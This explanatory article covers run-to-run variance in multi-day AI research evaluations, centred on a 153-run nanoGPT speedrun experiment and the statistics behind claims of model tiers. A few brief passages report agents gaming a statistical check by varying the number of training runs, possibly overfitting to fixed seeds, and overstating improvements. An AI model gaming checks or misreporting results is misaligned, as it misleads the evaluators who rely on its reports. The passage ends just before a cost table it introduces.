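# Run-to-run variance, scarce replicates and the reliability of performance tiers when frontier AI models do multi-day research tasks

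## Why the same model scores differently each time it does a long research task

An AI agent is a language model plus software, which evaluators call the harness, that lets it open files, write and run code, read the output and keep working unattended for hours or days. For years, evaluators measured language models mainly with benchmarks in which a model answers a fixed list of questions and a program checks the answers against a key. As agents have improved, evaluators have also begun to give them open research problems and let them work for days.

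In a typical long research task, the agent must bring a small neural network to a set level of accuracy with as little training as possible. It starts from a working training program, then repeatedly edits the program, runs a training job, reads the resulting error, and decides whether the edit helped and what to try next. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in detail. The agent in that paper can submit work for a score as often as it likes. When it stops on its own, the harness restarts it with a short prompt and keeps its files and conversation in place. One run can try hundreds of candidate solutions. The longest runs in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment with 153 runs of 18 models, lasted eight days.

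The score on a long research task can depend on the machine as well as the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains that a static benchmark scores the model's output directly, whereas an agent installs software, runs tests and uses up memory on the machine it works on. Luck also affects the score more, because a week of research yields only one result. When a model answers 500 questions, it has good luck on some and bad luck on others, and much of that luck cancels out within a single run.

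Here, a run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from launch to final score. A replicate is a further independent run with the same model, harness, task and budget, and run-to-run variance is the spread of final scores among replicates. Evaluators often call replicates "seeds", after the number that fixes a program's random choices, but they have less control than the name suggests. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) notes that the model's provider does not expose its sampling seeds, so repeating sessions is the only way to measure the variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave their main runs seed numbers, but these were only labels because the code never read them.

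### Where the differences come from

Almost every part of an evaluation can introduce variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists the wording of the task, the model and its tools, outside services, the harness with its retries and timeouts, and the scoring program. It notes that benchmarks seldom quantify any of these.

The most familiar source of variation is the random sampling a model uses to write. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it draws less probable tokens. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so once two runs differ in one token, their later probabilities differ too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness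 in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated attempts by the same agents at software repair tasks and found that the first difference always fell within the first 1 percent of the text. For one model, the median position of that first difference was the fifth token.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, delays the split but doesn't prevent it. In the same study, a model was run twice at temperature 0 on a task that required adding a method to a class in Django, a web programming library. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

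Small differences in wording can have lasting effects on a long task, because an early choice can steer everything after it. Cai and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on one puzzle. The runs levelled off at very different scores, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. The researchers then had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches, and used its judgements to map them. Submissions from one run tended to stay in one area of the map, which they call an idea basin. When they cleared the agent's conversation at intervals but kept its files, the average score over 11 tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the accumulated conversation helps keep a run in its basin.

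An invented example shows how one such choice can affect the scores. Suppose an agent must decide on its first afternoon whether to tune the existing training method or replace it, and goes each way half the time. Runs that tune finish around 20 points out of 100, and runs that replace finish around 60. Within either branch, the scores scatter by about 4 points. The average over many runs is 40, which almost no run scores. The scatter within the branches contributes 4² = 16 to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and the choice between them contributes 20² = 400, for a total of 416. The square root of that is about 20 points, five times the scatter within a branch, and a chart of the scores has two peaks. If the branches instead finished around 37 and 43, the variance would fall to 16 + 9 = 25, the peaks would merge into one, and nobody could tell from the final scores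 that the runs had taken two different approaches.

Researchers disagree about how suddenly runs diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes a "bifurcation" in which every extra decision point gives an early divergence another chance to grow. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that failing runs drifted away gradually, with each departure from the standard sequence of tool calls making another more likely. It rejected the idea that a single wrong early call sends a run off course, because successful and failed runs would then look clearly different from the first calls onward. The result applies only in part to research, because an open problem has no standard sequence to depart from. A sudden split tends to produce separate peaks in the distribution of scores, while gradual drift can produce one broad peak, and either can leave two replicates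 far apart.

How much choices matter also depends on the task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated runs on six scientific benchmarks and found that gains from straightforward engineering, such as swapping in a stronger base network, appeared in every run, while gains that depended on an insight varied more. Cai and colleagues argue that, in general, replicates disagree most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because every run succeeds at a trivial task and every run fails at a hopeless one. They confirmed this pattern with small models on logic puzzles of adjustable size, where the spread peaked when a model achieved about half of what a strong conventional solver did. It is a reasonable guess that the same pattern holds for week-long research, since evaluators choose research tasks because models can partly do them.

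The experiments themselves are also noisy. Training the same network twice with different seeds gives slightly different errors, and the agent has to judge from such figures whether an edit helped. If it tries 20 edits that do nothing, the luckiest will, on average, look better than its true value by nearly 1.9 times the typical noise of one measurement. *AutoScientists* (2026) explains that when an agent always builds on the best program so far, one false winner becomes the baseline for every later comparison, and the error compounds. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) checked the improvements that agents claimed in 119 existing runs against the logged results and found that only 16 to 29 percent were real. Noise may not explain all of the shortfall, since an agent can also overstate a result it has read correctly.

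A mistake of this sort can determine the score of a whole run. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, describes an agent that built its own detector for successful placements and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Three of those attempts failed, all without any movement, so the calibration data showed little of what failure usually looks like. The detector then reported success 699 times and was wrong 91 percent of the time. The agent stored the detector's verdict in its memory as fact, and every later session inherited it. That run scored 4.6 percent, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

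Hardware adds variation that no setting in the harness removes. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order in which they add a list of numbers can change the last digit of the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) traces diverging answers to this effect. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests they handle together. The rounding usually changes nothing visible, but it can swap the order of two candidate tokens that are almost tied. In one case, "have" had a probability of 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent on one configuration, while "know" ranked higher on another.

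An outside evaluator has little control over any of this. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, gives the changing load on the provider's servers as the main reason why identical requests get different answers. People who run their own models have remedies. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of addition and obtained identical results for the main layers of a model on three generations of GPU. They also found that one model's standard prompt contained the date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different input. With a commercial model, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out, the version behind a given name and the routing of requests may also change during the runs.

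Crashes and restarts affect long runs more than short ones. Anthropic found that infrastructure errors caused up to 5.8 percent of tasks in one coding benchmark to fail, many of them because a brief spike in memory use made the system kill the agent's container (the sealed environment it works in). Looser resource limits cut the rate to 0.5 percent. If a run has a 1 percent chance of crashing in any hour, the chance of at least one crash is 21 percent over a day and 62 percent over four days. The score then depends on how the agent recovers and how the evaluator counts the failure. Prime Intellect adjusted its restart logic during its experiment and noticed that some models handled errors and restarts differently from others. It mostly counted such failures against the model, because other runs in the same environment stayed healthy. That is defensible, but it means the score partly measures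 how a model handles interruptions, which some runs face more than others.

Scoring is the last source of variation. If the agent's product is a training recipe, its score depends on the random seeds the evaluator uses to train it, and an agent that reports the best of many attempts will tend to report a lucky one. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) therefore re-runs a claimed best result on new seeds before accepting it, and Prime Intellect requires eight training runs of a recipe before it accepts a record. These checks establish how good the recipe is, but not what the model would have found if it did the research task again, so *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) treats measurement noise separately from run-to-run variance. In the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, where agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, the typical spread among replicates was about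 twenty times the scoring noise.

### Averages, errors and the price of precision

Take three replicates with invented scores of 40, 50 and 60. Their mean is 50. The standard deviation, written σ, is the typical distance of a single run's score from the model's long-run average, and three scores allow only an estimate of it. The distances from the mean are −10, 0 and 10, and their squares add up to 200. Division by 2 gives a variance of 100, and the square root is 10. (The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean comes from the same three scores, which makes them look closer together than they are.)

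The standard error is the typical error of the average. For n independent runs it equals σ/√n, here 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error to 2.9 points takes four times as many runs, 12 instead of 3, and each extra run takes several days.

Scoring each run more times costs less than adding runs, but it reduces the standard error less. If the evaluator scores each of n runs m times, with scoring noise σₛ, the standard error becomes √((σ² + σₛ²/m)/n), where σ now excludes scoring noise and measures only the spread among runs. Increasing m shrinks only the σₛ²/m term. When σ is twenty times σₛ, even perfect scoring would reduce the standard error by only about a tenth of one percent.

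A confidence interval is a range around the mean, calculated from the standard error. If an evaluator repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's long-run average. With many runs, the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With three, the estimate of the standard deviation is so rough that the multiplier rises to 4.30, a value from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use for small samples. Three runs with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 therefore give an interval from 25 to 75. Twelve runs with the same mean and standard deviation would narrow it to between 44 and 56.

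Those multipliers assume that scores follow a bell curve around the average. The agent that chooses between branches at 20 and 60 violates that assumption. In a quarter of all three-run studies, all three runs take the same branch, and the evaluator gets a narrow interval around 20 or 60 that almost always misses the true average of 40. The nominal 95 percent interval therefore contains the true average only about three-quarters of the time, and the evaluator can't detect the problem from the three scores alone. The formulas also apply only to averages, not to the best-of-n score, which is the highest result among n runs (60 in the first example). That score tends to rise as n grows, and σ/√n does not measure its error.

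### Three meanings of "tier"

Prime Intellect writes that its results "clearly separate models into different tiers", but it doesn't define a tier. The word could imply at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most modest claim is that the groups' averages differ by more than chance would produce. Replicates of each model support this claim if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Even then, the scores of single runs may overlap almost completely. Suppose a second model faces the same two branches and takes the better one 60 percent of the time rather than 50. Its long-run average is 44 instead of 40, and hundreds of runs of each model would establish the difference. But every run of either model finishes near 20 or near 60, so a single score is very weak evidence of which model produced it.

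"Tier" can also mean a group of models with a gap below it, a range of scores that contains no models. Differences in averages do not show that such a gap exists. If ten models had true averages of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, the top model would clearly be better than the bottom one, but there would be no natural place to divide them into tiers. To show a gap, an evaluator must test enough models to see how their scores are spaced, and measure the averages precisely enough that the gap is wider than the errors on either side of it. Even then, the gap exists only among the models tested, and the next release may score in the middle of it.

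In its strongest sense, "tier" means that models in the upper group have an ability the others lack. They might, for instance, recognise that a result lies within the noise and repeat the experiment before building on it. Even a large gap in scores cannot establish this, because a model can score higher by doing the same things faster or a little more reliably. The evidence has to come from records of what the agents did, like those Shi and colleagues analyse, and preferably also from trials in which the weaker models get more time and still never do it. The number of runs limits this evidence too, because a behaviour that occurs in 60 percent of a model's runs will be absent from all three of its replicates about 6 percent of the time.

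## A 153-run experiment that reported clear tiers

The claim about tiers comes from the 153-run experiment by Elie Bakouch and others at Prime Intellect, which trains models and builds tools for autonomous research. They gave every model the same research problem and let the most promising runs continue for days. They knew of no earlier published experiment of this kind at this scale. They contrast it with Anthropic's internal evaluation, which uses a single CPU machine, and OpenAI's, which uses one GPU for less than a day. The evaluation organisation METR had tried six agents on another version of the same problem.

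### The task

The problem comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. In each training step, the program reads a batch of text (about half a million tokens here), measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The validation loss is the same prediction error measured on text kept out of training. The target is a validation loss of 3.28, at which the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones.

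In the contest's original form, the fastest training wins and competitors may change almost anything. Prime Intellect used a newer track that counts training steps instead of time. On this track, competitors may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes) and related settings, such as the starting values and the learning rate (the size of the changes). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that a slow method still counts as progress if it needs fewer steps. A month before the results came out, Bakouch (2026) said in a talk, *the era of (auto) research*, that this track is closer to research because competitors look for the best method, however long it takes to run.

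The agents began with a well-tuned program that needs 3,290 training steps. The best human result, still an open submission when Prime Intellect wrote, was 2,600 steps, a gap of 690 steps or about a fifth of the original training. An agent's record is the lowest step count at which its recipe has passed an official check, so an agent with a record of 2,945 has closed half the gap.

Each run had its own machine with eight H200 GPUs. The agent received the code, a rulebook and one message telling it to keep beating its own best result and never to stop or ask for input. It could access its own files, the training data and the model provider's servers, but nothing else on the internet. It knew that a better method existed and had to find it without help.

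Prime Intellect cut off internet access because of an earlier experiment, described in its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Over two weeks in spring, two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, and people stepped in about 100 times to check, correct or restart them. The agents could read other competitors' submissions. They reached 2,930 and 2,950 steps, ahead of the human record at the time, but they depended on those submissions for new ideas. When the researchers demanded original ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. GPT-5.5, the model used by the agent that reached 2,950, reached only 3,234 in the August experiment, without internet access. Access to other people's work probably explains much of the difference, but the spring agent also had far more time and human help. The August scores therefore measure how well a model does on its own, from what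 it learned in training. Models with later training data may know more of the relevant papers, a difference Prime Intellect accepted deliberately.

### What the record check establishes

To claim a record, an agent runs a command that trains its recipe eight times, using fixed seeds that the agent cannot change. A locked program accepts the claim if the average loss across the eight runs is below 3.27859. The threshold is lower than 3.28 because a recipe whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 would average below 3.28 over eight runs about half the time.

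The noise in the trainings determines how large the margin must be. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports ten public trainings of the contest's tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, with an average loss of 3.27866 and a standard deviation of 0.00134. The average of eight such trainings has a standard error of 0.00134/√8, or 0.00047, which puts the bar three standard errors below 3.28. If losses follow a bell curve, a recipe that truly averages 3.28 would pass about 1.5 times in a thousand. Prime Intellect estimates roughly one in a thousand. The ten trainings' average of 3.27866 narrowly misses Prime Intellect's bar, which helps explain why the agents started at 3,290 steps when the contest lists the same baseline at 3,250.

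An agent can make many claims in one run, and each is another chance to pass by luck, but the machine's speed limits how many it can check. The 10,000 trainings in the spring used about 14,000 GPU-hours, or about ten minutes each on eight GPUs, although the agents cut some of them short. At that pace, one check takes nearly an hour and a half, so about 17 fit in a day. Even if all 17 checks were of recipes whose true average was 3.28, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be below 2 percent, using Prime Intellect's figure for the chance of each.

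Using a fixed set of eight seeds prevents models from gaming the statistical test by varying the number of training runs, as they had in earlier experiments. But an agent sees the eight losses each time and can gradually fit its recipe to those particular seeds. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* avoids this by testing the chosen optimizer on two seeds that the search never used. Prime Intellect describes no such final test, so the records may be slightly too good, though the bias is probably small compared with differences of a hundred steps or more.

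Passing the check makes it very likely that Fable 5's best recipe reaches the target in 2,726 steps. The check does not rule out luck in the research itself, so a second run of Fable 5 might still have ended at 2,700 or 2,900 steps.

### One day for several runs, more days for one

For most entries, Prime Intellect launched at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. This took less compute than repeating the long runs, but Prime Intellect would have had to repeat them to learn how much the research itself varies.

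Stopping the repeat runs early saves a lot of compute. Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. Two further runs that stop after a day add 384 GPU-hours, compared with 3,340 if both go the full distance. However, every result beyond the first day or so then rests on a single run per entry.

The selection also turns the 24-hour scores into best-of-n scores, which favour models with more runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the model's mean, and the best of eight is 1.42 better. Prime Intellect's article does not break the 153 runs down by model. Three runs for each of the 20 entries in its table would account for only 60 of them. Some of the rest tested different levels of reasoning effort or gave agents a tool for searching papers, but the article gives no number for these.

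Prime Intellect reports that two runs of the same model with the same harness were about 54 steps apart at 24 "agent-hours", 43 apart after 100 experiments and 40 apart after 300,000 output tokens (text the model wrote). Some of the difference at 24 hours may come from one run working faster than the other. The smaller figures may also reflect an earlier point in the runs, when replicates had had less time to diverge.

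The typical difference of 54 steps between two runs of one model is almost a quarter of the 230 steps between the best and worst 24-hour records in the results table. The article doesn't say whether 54 is a mean or a median, or how many pairs of runs and which models it covers. A single figure for all models could also mislead. The weakest entries improved on the baseline by only about 50 steps, so their replicates have little room to differ unless some fail completely. Stronger models have more room, and their spread may well exceed 54 steps. The article gives no figure for day three or day eight because no entry had a second run to compare by then.

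### The results

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the page that accompanies the article, lists the best run of each entry. Fewer steps are better.

| Model (developer) | Harness | Record at 24 hours | Final record | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
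| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,170 | 3,110 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Grok CLI | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 |
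| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | Qwen Code | 3,225 | 3,120 | 1.9 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | Pi | 3,200 | 3,150 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Claude Code | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,214 | 3,214 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Grok CLI | none listed | 3,220 | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | Muse Code | none listed | 3,230 | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Pi | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 |
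| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 (Moonshot AI) | Kimi Code | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | Claude Code | none | none | none listed |

Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record, and Opus 5 closed 54 percent. At the low end, Kimi K2.7 closed 7 percent, and GLM 5.3 set no record.

The scores in the final column come from runs that lasted from 0.6 to 8.7 days, and the extra time mattered. At 24 hours, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart. Fable 5 then removed another 284 steps, more than Opus 5 had removed in its first 24 hours. Their final records are 194 steps apart, but Fable 5 ran for three times as long as Opus 5.

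Further down the ranking, the order changes after the first day. Sonnet 5 was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 at 24 hours but finished 87 steps behind, having run for two days while Opus 4.8 ran for three. Qwen3.8 Max was behind both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at 24 hours, then gained 105 steps and finished well ahead of both. Its run lasted 1.9 days, while their listed runs ended after 1.1 days. The article gives no reason for each run ending, and a longer run might have helped DeepSeek V4 Pro as much as it helped Qwen3.8 Max, or not at all. More time doesn't guarantee a large gain, since Muse Spark 1.1 ran for 3.7 days and gained only 8 steps after the first day.

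The harness also differs between entries. Most models ran in their developer's own software, but several did not, which complicates comparisons even within a model family. GLM 5.2 reached 3,150 steps in Pi, while the newer GLM 5.3 set no record in Claude Code. Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 in the same harness, but its run was less than a quarter as long. Prime Intellect nearly always chose the maximum reasoning effort, but Fable 5's best run used a lower setting, and a few trial runs suggested that the higher settings often led to similar results.

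Kimi K3 is the only model in the table with two harnesses. It finished at 2,930 steps in Prime Agent, which Prime Intellect built, and at 2,974 in Kimi Code. That 44-step gap is smaller than the typical gap between two runs with the same harness after a day, so it could easily be luck. Better evidence that harnesses change how models work comes from *Prime Agent* (2026), which compares 18 runs of three models on the same speedrun, with two or three replicates per harness. It counts the experiments that agents set up outside the training program, such as a simulation of a new optimizer on artificial data. DeepSeek V4 Pro created about six times as many of these per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code, the harness of its entry in the table. It is unclear whether the additional experiments would have improved its record.

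Prime Intellect also changed its launcher during the experiment. It adjusted the restart logic and how the software detected that an agent had finished, and one change affected the launching of subagents, the helpers to which an agent can delegate work. It saw no major effect on the results, but the spring experiment gives some reason for caution. In that experiment, the agent running Opus 4.7 stopped working. It looked at the latest public submissions only after a restart, and found the method that became the basis of its best recipe. The August agents had no internet access, so a restart could not have helped them in that way, but it could still have prompted an agent to reconsider its plan.

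### The case for tiers

In addition to the final records, Prime Intellect compared each model's best run at equal budgets, measured in hours, experiments or output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on all three measures, and the order of the models was nearly the same whether the budget was measured in hours or experiments. The company concludes that the leaders are not ahead merely because they do more.

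This addresses the most obvious objection to the table, that Fable 5 won because it ran longest. It is weaker evidence against the objection that the winning runs were lucky, because all three comparisons use the same best run of each model. A lucky discovery in that run would improve the model's position in all three. The number of entries also falls as the budget grows, from 17 at one day to seven at three days. Opus 5 is not among the seven because its run ended at 2.9 days.

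Results from a different task give some support to Prime Intellect's ranking of Opus 5 above Sonnet 5. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026) had agents improve programs used to simulate atoms and reported the runs individually. Each model had three runs on each of two problems, and on both problems every Sonnet 5 run did worse than every Opus 5 run. However, chance alone would separate two groups of three this cleanly one time in ten.

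The rest of the evidence comes from the traces, the records of what the agents did. Prime Intellect found that almost all models came up with the same winning ideas, none of them fundamentally new, but differed in how well they experimented. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after one training run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own programming errors. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran the full eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. After adding a new component, they retested the older ones and removed any that had stopped helping. They also returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting in this way, and one such late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

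The rulebook's estimate of the noise in the trainings was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on that estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agents also discovered that repeating the same recipe on the same seed changes the loss a little, because the GPUs add variation. This had been left out of the rulebook on purpose. The GPU variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows this can compare two recipes on one shared seed, where most of the seed's effect is common to both.

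An experiment by Kimi K3 shows why this helps. The agent used a numerical simulation to improve a formula inside the optimizer, then tried the result in training. The loss was 3.28895 with the new formula and 3.28684 with the old one. If the spread among the ten baseline trainings applies here, the difference between two trainings of the same recipe on different seeds would have a standard deviation of 0.0019, so the observed difference of 0.0021 would be very weak evidence. If both trainings used the same seed, it would be reasonable evidence that the new formula is worse.

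The traces make the tiers more plausible because they suggest why the scores differ, and a habit that appears many times in one run is unlikely to be an accident of that run. But except for the figures on noise, Prime Intellect gives examples of these habits, not counts for each model, and it describes no procedure for rating traces without knowing which model wrote them. Run length is again a confounder. An agent can return to an idea it rejected on day one only if it is still working on day two, so some of the habits seen in strong models may result from long runs.

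Prime Intellect does not specify how many tiers there are or which models belong to each. It describes "models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5" as dramatically better than the rest, but Kimi K3 finished within 10 steps of Opus 5, though its run lasted 17 hours longer. At 24 hours, Opus 5 had been 80 steps ahead. Whether Kimi K3 belongs with the leaders therefore depends on whether the models are compared at 24 hours or at the end of their runs.

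Prime Intellect warns that "our benchmark has a lot of variance", which it attributes to noise in training and to the randomness of the models over such a complex process. Just before the claim about tiers, it adds, "We can't average over many replicates due to compute constraints". It says it is working on more runs per model and more combinations of models and harnesses. Its listed public materials include the traces and a ledger of the individual runs. The results page shows only each entry's best run and 41 selected traces, so a reader who wants the spread for a particular model has to reconstruct it from the ledger.

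## What three runs per model can show about two models

After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart, so luck alone could easily produce the 35-step gap between the best runs of Fable 5 and Opus 5. To work out how large a gap would be unlikely to arise by luck, an evaluator needs σ, the standard deviation of a single run's score. Prime Intellect doesn't report σ, but its figure of 54 steps allows a rough estimate.

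### From a distance to a standard deviation

Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent runs then follows a bell curve centred on zero. Its variance is the sum of the two runs' variances, 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2·σ, or 1.414σ. Ignoring sign, the mean difference is 1.128σ and the median is 0.954σ. The mean is higher because a few pairs of runs differ by much more than the rest.

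The post doesn't specify whether 54 steps is the mean or the median distance. σ is about 48 steps (54/1.128) if it is the mean and about 57 (54/0.954) if it is the median. Using the lower value, 48, favors the benchmark because it assumes less variation between runs.

The bell curve is a bigger assumption. Suppose a model finishes at 2,990 steps in nine runs out of ten and stays at the baseline of 3,290 in the tenth. Two of its runs differ 18 percent of the time, always by 300 steps, so the mean distance is again 54. But σ is now 90, nearly twice the bell-curve estimate. Three replicates would include no failure 73 percent of the time, and the evaluator would then see three identical scores.

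The choice of budget also affects σ. Two runs of one model were 43 steps apart after 100 experiments, and if that is also a mean, σ at that point is about 38. A smaller σ helps only if the gaps between models do not shrink as much. Readers can check this in Prime Intellect's interactive chart, which compares the models' best records at a chosen number of experiments. Switching from hours to experiments barely changes the order of the models, but the size of the gaps also matters.

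### The margin of error on a difference

With three runs of a model, the standard error of its average is 48/√3, or about 28 steps. The difference between two models' averages combines two such errors. The standard rule, given by Miller (2024) in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is to add their squares and take the square root. Here that gives 48·√(2/3), or about 39 steps. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 77 steps, or 91 if σ is 57 instead of 48.

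Suppose model A's three runs average 35 steps better than model B's. The 95 percent interval for the true difference then runs from 42 steps in B's favour to 112 steps in A's. The models could be equally good, but A could also be much better or B modestly better.

The margin of 77 steps assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. An evaluator who has only the six runs must estimate σ from them, and the estimate is poor. Each model contributes two degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information about the spread, which is one fewer than its number of runs. With four degrees of freedom in total, the estimate falls below half the true σ in about 9 percent of studies and exceeds one and a half times the true σ in about 6 percent.

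When the estimate of the standard deviation is too low, the margin is too narrow, and a difference due to chance can be mistaken for a real one. Student's t distribution corrects for this by using a larger multiplier, 2.78 for four degrees of freedom. If the six runs gave an estimate of 48 steps, the margin would be 109 steps instead of 77. An evaluator who kept the multiplier of 1.96 would declare two identical models different about 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

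Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a similar problem in tests that a model passes or fails question by question. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the multiplier of 1.96 when samples are large. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true accuracy, then counted how often the usual interval contained that accuracy. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Intervals for the difference between two models also contained the true value less often than they should. If a model answers three out of three questions correctly, its results show no variation, so the formula gives an interval of zero width.

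The speedrun could produce the same symptom if all three runs of a weak model ended without a record. However, the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend in place of the usual formula are mostly designed for answers scored as right or wrong. For a step count, the t distribution serves the same purpose, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

The bootstrap avoids assuming that scores follow a bell curve, but it works poorly with only three runs. It estimates the margin of error by drawing many new samples from the observed scores, with repeats allowed. With three scores, one sample in nine consists of the same run repeated three times, and the bootstrap's standard error is about 18 percent smaller than the usual formula gives. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested the bootstrap on programs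 that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. Its intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three, even though they combined results from 26 games. The speedrun is a single task, so an evaluator can't combine results across tasks to compensate for having so few runs.

A better remedy is to pool the spread across models. The evaluator calculates the variance among each model's own replicates and then averages those variances, so differences between models do not affect the result. If the 17 entries with a 24-hour record had three runs each, they would provide 34 degrees of freedom. The multiplier would fall to 2.03 and the margin to 80 steps, close to the 77 steps that would apply if σ were known. Pooling can't take the margin below 77, because it improves the estimate of σ but doesn't make the runs less variable.

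Pooling also assumes that all models vary equally, which is doubtful here because the weakest entries barely moved from the baseline. Suppose two strong models each have a σ of 70 steps, while pooling all models gives 48. The pooled margin of 80 steps would then be too small, and the two strong models would appear to differ about 16 percent of the time even if they were equally good. An evaluator could reduce this risk by pooling only models with similar scores.

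### How many runs a difference needs, and what they cost

To plan a study, an evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and calculates how many runs per model are needed to detect it. The usual goal is a statistical power of 80 percent, meaning that four out of five such studies would detect a true difference of size δ.

The calculation has two parts. To count as a detection, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short about half the time. The true difference must therefore lie further out, and 0.84 standard errors further is enough, because 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. With n runs of each model, the standard error is σ·√(2/n), so

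δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ²

The constants in front of σ²/δ² multiply to 15.7, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round to 16 in their shortcut, 16σ²/δ². Because δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

Miller derives a more general formula for tests with many questions. In one of his examples, detecting a three-percentage-point difference takes 969 questions. His formula also includes the variation between questions, since a new set of questions could favour a different model. A study with one task cannot measure that variation, so even hundreds of speedruns could show only which model is better at this speedrun. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, because subtracting two scores on the same question removes the difficulty they share. The speedruns cannot be paired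 this way, since nothing links the first run of Fable 5 to the first run of Opus 5.

Each run occupies eight GPUs, so a one-day run takes 192 GPU-hours and an eight-day run takes 1,536. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a machine with eight H200s at $47.76 an hour in many regions, or $5.97 per GPU-hour. At that price, a one-day run costs $1,146 and an eight-day run costs $9,170. The table shows what is needed to compare two models with 80 percent power. Its GPU-hours and costs cover both models and use the lower estimate of σ.

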